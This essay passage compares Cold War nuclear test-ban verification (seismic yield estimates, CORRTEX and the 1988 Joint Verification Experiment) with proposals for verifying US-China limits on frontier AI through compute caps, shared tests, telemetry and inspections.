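The limit was a compromise within the American government. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, report that the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and his defence secretary then insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of these limits. Van der Vink and Paine think the government chose 150 mainly because it interfered least with American weapons programmes. The limit took effect only in 1976, so both sides had almost two years to test larger warheads first.

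The negotiators settled several other parts of the parameter in the 1970s. Each side would test only at declared sites, and the other would estimate the yield from seismic waves. They also agreed to excuse one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. They left open how to convert a seismic signal into kilotons.

*Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties* describes detecting and identifying explosions of this size as easy, but estimating their yield as "remarkably contentious". Analysts averaged the magnitude, M, recorded at many stations and used a formula of the form

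M = A + B log q + bias correction

where q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B come from past explosions of known yield. American analysts had derived these constants from their own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The hot rock under Nevada absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy, whereas the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan absorbs much less. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore looked larger than an equal one in Nevada, and the bias correction was meant to remove the difference. American scientists already knew that this mattered. When they applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965, they got 300 kilotons.

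In 1974, US officials considered their yield estimates accurate to within a factor of two. By the convention van der Vink and Paine use, 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would then fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Some of this error was random, and analysts could reduce it by combining different kinds of seismic wave. With three independent methods, each accurate to a factor of two, the combined factor is 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5. But an error in the bias correction was systematic, so averaging could not remove it. To correct it, the Americans needed the true yields of some Soviet explosions.

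The treaty provided for this exchange of data, but only on ratification. Senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted the yield estimates, which the data would have improved. The exchange finally took place in June 1988.

From 1976 the US Air Force reported Soviet tests well above the limit, and Moscow rejected the American complaints. The Air Force's scientific panel agreed in 1977 that its estimates needed a bias correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. If the uncorrected estimates were twice the true yield, half the correction on the logarithmic magnitude scale would reduce them by a factor of only 1.41, and a legal 150-kiloton test would still be estimated at 212 kilotons. From 1981 the US government repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet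 Nuclear Tests*, attributed the accusations to a failure to account properly for the geology.

Officials also misdescribed the random error. Defence Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons could really have been 300. That was possible, but a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1-in-40 chance of being measured at 150 or lower, and the same chance of being measured above 600. Even a 200-kiloton test would have about a 21% chance of being measured below the 150-kiloton limit. If the random errors were independent, four such tests would all pass only 0.2% of the time. The Nixon and Ford administrations had considered a factor-of-two uncertainty good enough because the Soviet Union would need a series of illegal tests to gain much from cheating, and a whole series was unlikely to escape detection.

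### The Joint Verification Experiment

President Reagan wanted an on-site method called CORRTEX instead. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments record how quickly it shortens. The faster the shock wave expands, the larger the yield. The administration expected CORRTEX to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 in familiar kinds of rock, but an error of one metre in the distance between the cable and the bomb could change an estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50 kilotons.

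The two governments agreed to try the method together. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, weapons scientists from both sides met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, who were stuck on verification procedures. They planned one nuclear explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another at the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Both sides measured both explosions on site.

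The Nevada result was awkward for Washington because press reports put the CORRTEX readings at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. Distant Soviet seismic stations measured 140. The State Department declared that the test had complied with the treaty. If the true yield was 140, the higher CORRTEX reading was 16% too large, well within the method's stated error. For the Soviet explosion, *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, by Sykes and Ekström, reports a seismic estimate of 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements.

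During the experiment, each side saw the other's instruments measure an explosion that it was also measuring itself. An American test had produced a reading above 150 kilotons, so such a reading no longer had to mean cheating. In February 1990 the US government stopped alleging "likely" violations in its report on Soviet compliance. A new protocol that June let each side measure the other's larger tests on site, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September.

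Van der Vink and Paine doubt that the long detour through CORRTEX was necessary. A 1988 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that well-calibrated seismic methods would be about as accurate as CORRTEX. In 1986, Soviet scientists had let an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, install seismic stations around the Kazakh site. Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials who opposed a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay one. Paine worked for the council, which favoured a ban, but a former Reagan defence official gave a similar account from the other side. The official wrote in 1988 that some colleagues regarded CORRTEX's limitations as virtues because work on it used up time.

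The experiment therefore probably did more to make a measurement acceptable than to make it accurate. But it gave neither side a reason to want the treaty, and governments that wanted to delay could always ask for another study.

### Practising before the negotiations

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts to prepare for a complete ban on nuclear tests. Its seismologists, who came from Western, Soviet-bloc and neutral countries, designed a system for exchanging seismic data worldwide but left governments to decide whether it was good enough to verify a treaty.

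The group tested its designs on real data. In 1984, stations in more than 30 countries exchanged basic readings, such as when each wave arrived. A 1991 trial added full recordings of the waves. Formal negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty did not open until January 1994, and in 1995 a third trial began sending data to a prototype international centre in Virginia. By the time diplomats had to choose a monitoring system, the experts had spent 17 years finding out where data went missing and which stations' readings disagreed.

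Countries could take part in the monitoring work without accepting any limit on their weapons, so it continued even when there was no hope of a political agreement. The work didn't remove the political obstacles, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, is still not in force, partly because the United States and China haven't ratified it. The treaty's monitoring network works anyway, and it detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

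### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials have only recently resumed talks about AI. After a meeting in May 2024, they held no official AI dialogue for more than two years, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). The two governments did agree in November 2024 on the use of AI in nuclear command and control, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025).

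When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the leaders agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold another exchange in November.

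The United States and China have not said publicly what counts as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release, but China's public summary did not mention them. Even so, the channel could give the two governments their first shared AI parameter. To use it, they will have to decide which incidents are serious enough to report and how soon to report them.

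Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope is unclear because Bessent referred once to "any military decisions" and once to launching a "major military operation". Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) says that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. Checking it would be very difficult because an inspector would need to see inside a rival's command system and then judge whether an officer who approved a computer's recommendation in two seconds had really been involved.

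Researchers from the two countries have gone further than their governments. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit organisation, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by American, Chinese and European authors. It examines how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check, and groups the methods into three complementary approaches:

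- **Oversight-based verification**, a label that fits auditors and inspectors.
- **Proof-based verification**, which fits cryptographic evidence and repeated calculations.
- **Infrastructure-based verification**, which fits devices in chips and data centres.

Shih and colleagues also discuss how rivals could develop such tools in a way that both trust. They say the methods vary in maturity and need more testing, involving public authorities and industry. Their paper gives officials from both sides a common text to debate, though it doesn't commit either government to anything.

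### Who gains from each parameter

The choice of what to measure also affects which side gains an advantage. American companies have far more AI chips than Chinese companies do. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 imply about 2 million H100-equivalents in China, while five American companies owned at least 11 million. Suppose the United States has 12 million, China has 2 million, and both run their chips at 40% of peak speed.

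| Rule | United States | China | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze chips at current numbers | Keeps 12 million | Keeps 2 million | Stays at 6 to 1 |
| Allow each side 4 million chips | Gives up 8 million | Can add 2 million | Disappears if China fills its quota |
| Allow 15% of chips for capabilities research | 1.8 million for research | 300,000 for research | Stays at 6 to 1 |
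| Cap each training run at 10^26 operations | Up to 1,500 such runs a year | Up to 250 such runs a year | Largest runs are equal, but not the number of runs |
| Cap pretraining loss | Probably stops first | Can catch up | Shrinks in pretraining, may grow in later training |
| Cap tested capability | Probably stops first | Can catch up | Shrinks in finished models, but not in chips |

Washington would prefer a freeze on chips, and Beijing an equal quota. Each could describe its rule as treating the two sides alike. They would also disagree about how to count China's many H20 chips.

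A cap on each training run helps the side with fewer chips by stopping its rival from training a much larger model. But the side with more chips can still run more experiments between training runs, and so get more capability from each run. China would therefore have reason to ask for a limit on total research computing as well, and the United States would have reason to resist.

Under a loss limit, a Chinese laboratory six months behind its American rival would catch up six months after the rival reached the limit, if it maintained its pace. Competition would then move to reinforcement learning, where extra chips would again help the Americans. The two sides would also have to adjust for their different tokenisers.

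A capability limit would let China catch up more completely, but the United States would still have six times as many chips and could quickly pull ahead again if the agreement collapsed. American negotiators might see this as a sensible reserve, while Chinese negotiators might see it as a threat. The United States would also have more secrets to lose during testing if its models were better.

These differences could make an agreement that combines limits easier to reach than one with a single limit. For example, the parties could cap capability, which would let China catch up, and freeze chips, which would let the United States keep its reserve. But the combined agreement would be harder to verify, because inspectors would have to measure both capability and chips.

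### Would China accept second place?

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China won't agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten throttling to encourage a deal that binds both sides. On this view, a freeze on chips is a poor opening offer because it would make the present ranking permanent. China is more likely to accept a rule that lets it catch up, and the threat of throttling would give it a further reason to agree.

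The threat may already be weakening. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence, and Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of them as they tried to build their own. He also thought Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", in which case American pressure could still work for some time. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese state media and commentators that more restrictions will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If they are right, each use of the threat reduces American leverage.

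Chinese writers object to who writes the safety standards, as well as to their country's rank. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues that American institutions write most safety standards for products built by American companies. She thinks terms such as "frontier threshold" also protect those companies and justify export controls. She writes that, from Beijing, a testing system based on American companies' closed models looks inseparable from those companies' interests.

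Dong nevertheless thinks verification should come before trust. She points out that Cold War arms control relied on seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections because the two sides distrusted each other. For AI, she proposes testing models for dangerous abilities before release and keeping tamper-evident records of what they do afterwards. She wants third parties to be able to repeat the tests, and she doesn't want the developer alone to hold the records. She does not propose a cap on chips or training.

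China Daily quotes another commentator, Teng, who would limit cooperation to shared risks, such as AI-enabled cybercrime and attacks by non-state actors. He would also include model safety testing, and he calls cooperation "responsible self-protection". Fudan University researchers also see practical value in continued talks, even though the rivalry over chips and computing has not eased.

These are the views of scholars and commentators, and the Chinese government could take a different position in negotiations. But they suggest that joint work on testing would be easier to start with than a limit on computing power. Dong's objection applies most strongly to testing, though, because somebody has to write the tests.

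### Work that could start before a deal

**Shared tests.** The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the two countries exchange methods of testing for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to discover new pathogens or evading human control. Officials could handle the more sensitive topics, and non-governmental experts the rest. The two sides would probably have to share their methods but not their most dangerous test questions, since a good test of whether a model can design a pathogen may contain information that would help someone design one.

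A shared text for measuring pretraining loss would be less dangerous. American and Chinese teams could each write half of it, seal it, and run it on open models both can inspect. They could learn how much their results differ before anything depended on those results.

**Joint trials of instruments.** The AI equivalent of the 1988 experiment would need one cluster in each country and a training run that neither side minded revealing. For example, 1,000 H100s running for ten days at 40% utilisation would perform about 3.4 × 10^23 operations. The host would seal a record of the true total. Both teams would estimate the total from power meters and network taps, then open the record and compare.

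They could repeat the exercise with the host trying to hide some of the work. If the visiting team caught all 20 of 20 independent attempts, it could conclude with 95% confidence that its instruments would catch at least 86% of attempts of that kind. A state planning to cheat might save its best method for later, so a perfect score would not prove that the system was secure.

**Pilot inspections.** Inspectors could also rehearse visits to a public research cluster, much as Britain and Norway did with a mock warhead. They would learn how long it takes to count the chips, what faults cause false alarms and which secrets an inspector might pick up by accident. The Institute for Progress recommends that the US government use its dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for managing rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes work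 together on the technical side.

Researchers could begin collecting data even sooner through an open observatory, a proposal for publicly funded computing centres to publish telemetry from their AI chips, such as power use, temperature and clock speed, with labels showing what each chip was doing. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer is a possible starting point. It has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, and Swiss researchers have used it to train Apertus, a model whose weights and training data are public. Companies with larger clusters are less likely to publish the labels.

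The precedent for the observatory is Galmon, a volunteer network that monitors Europe's Galileo navigation satellites. Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, and officials explained little. Within roughly two months, volunteers were using ordinary receivers to track the satellites and publish the faults they found. They could do this because the satellites broadcast their signals and the European Union publishes the format. Data centres don't broadcast comparable signals, so their operators would have to agree to share the readings.

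Telemetry already works fairly well on honest operators. In 2026, Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on readings taken once a second, and it distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. The classifier would still produce many false alarms if training were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are training and the classifier is equally accurate on both kinds of job. It would flag about 98 training jobs and about 178 non-training jobs, so only about a third of its alarms would be correct.

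An operator can also forge the readings, because today's chips report them through software that the operator controls. A voluntary observatory would mostly attract centres that nobody suspects. It would mainly be useful as a public record of how ordinary workloads look on different chips, which researchers from any country could use to test better instruments. It could do harm if a company took part and then claimed that taking part was enough verification.

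### The case against any agreement

Many American sceptics think China would cheat or refuse to stop. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes Vice President JD Vance, who, when asked whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. A sceptic who expects advanced AI to be militarily decisive will also find a 95% chance of catching a violation too low.

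Sceptics can also draw on the history of the test ban. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treats the treaty as a warning against signing before "ironclad" verification is in place. Its claim of Soviet violations has not held up well. Its complaint about timing still holds, because the two governments signed a limit on the size of tests before they could agree on how to measure them, and then spent years accusing each other of violations.

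Sceptics could also argue that the precedent shows very little about AI. The 150-kiloton limit required little sacrifice from either military, and both had already tested the larger warheads they wanted. An underground explosion of that size sends seismic waves around the world, while a training run can take place in an unremarkable building. The kiloton also stayed the same throughout the treaty's life, whereas each computing operation yields more capability every year. Fourteen years passed between the signing and the joint experiment, more than twice the time since GPT-3's release.

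The same rule might also bind the two countries unequally. American companies face more pressure than Chinese companies from a free press, lawsuits and employees who can speak publicly, so an American violation would be more likely to come out. Joint trials could make this worse by revealing what the instruments miss to a state that intended to cheat.

Some American officials prefer to rely on staying ahead. Bessent called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and a state that believes this has little reason to accept a rule that lets its rival catch up. After the May summit, the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that future meetings would manage tensions rather than resolve the core conflicts. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) adds that disputes over chips,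 military uses and relative advantage leave even safety talks open to suspicion.

Chinese sceptics have their own evidence. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips rented abroad. A Chinese official could conclude that Washington wants to limit whatever China is good at and remain unrestricted in everything else. The official would then see an inspector's request for a list of data centres as another way to find targets for sanctions.

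Supporters of a slowdown also have reason to be sceptical. Governments or companies that don't want a limit can fund verification research indefinitely and say the instruments aren't ready, much as American officials did with CORRTEX. The parties could guard against this by deciding before a trial what result would be good enough and what they would do if they got it.

The objections apply more strongly to signing a treaty now than to measuring things together. A joint trial on a public cluster wouldn't require China or the United States to give up any chips, and it would test the sceptics' doubts about the instruments. It would reveal much less about whether either country would accept a limit that required a real sacrifice. The Soviet Union and the United States agreed to a 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests partly because neither had to give up much, and a limit low enough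 to slow AI would require countries to give up far more.
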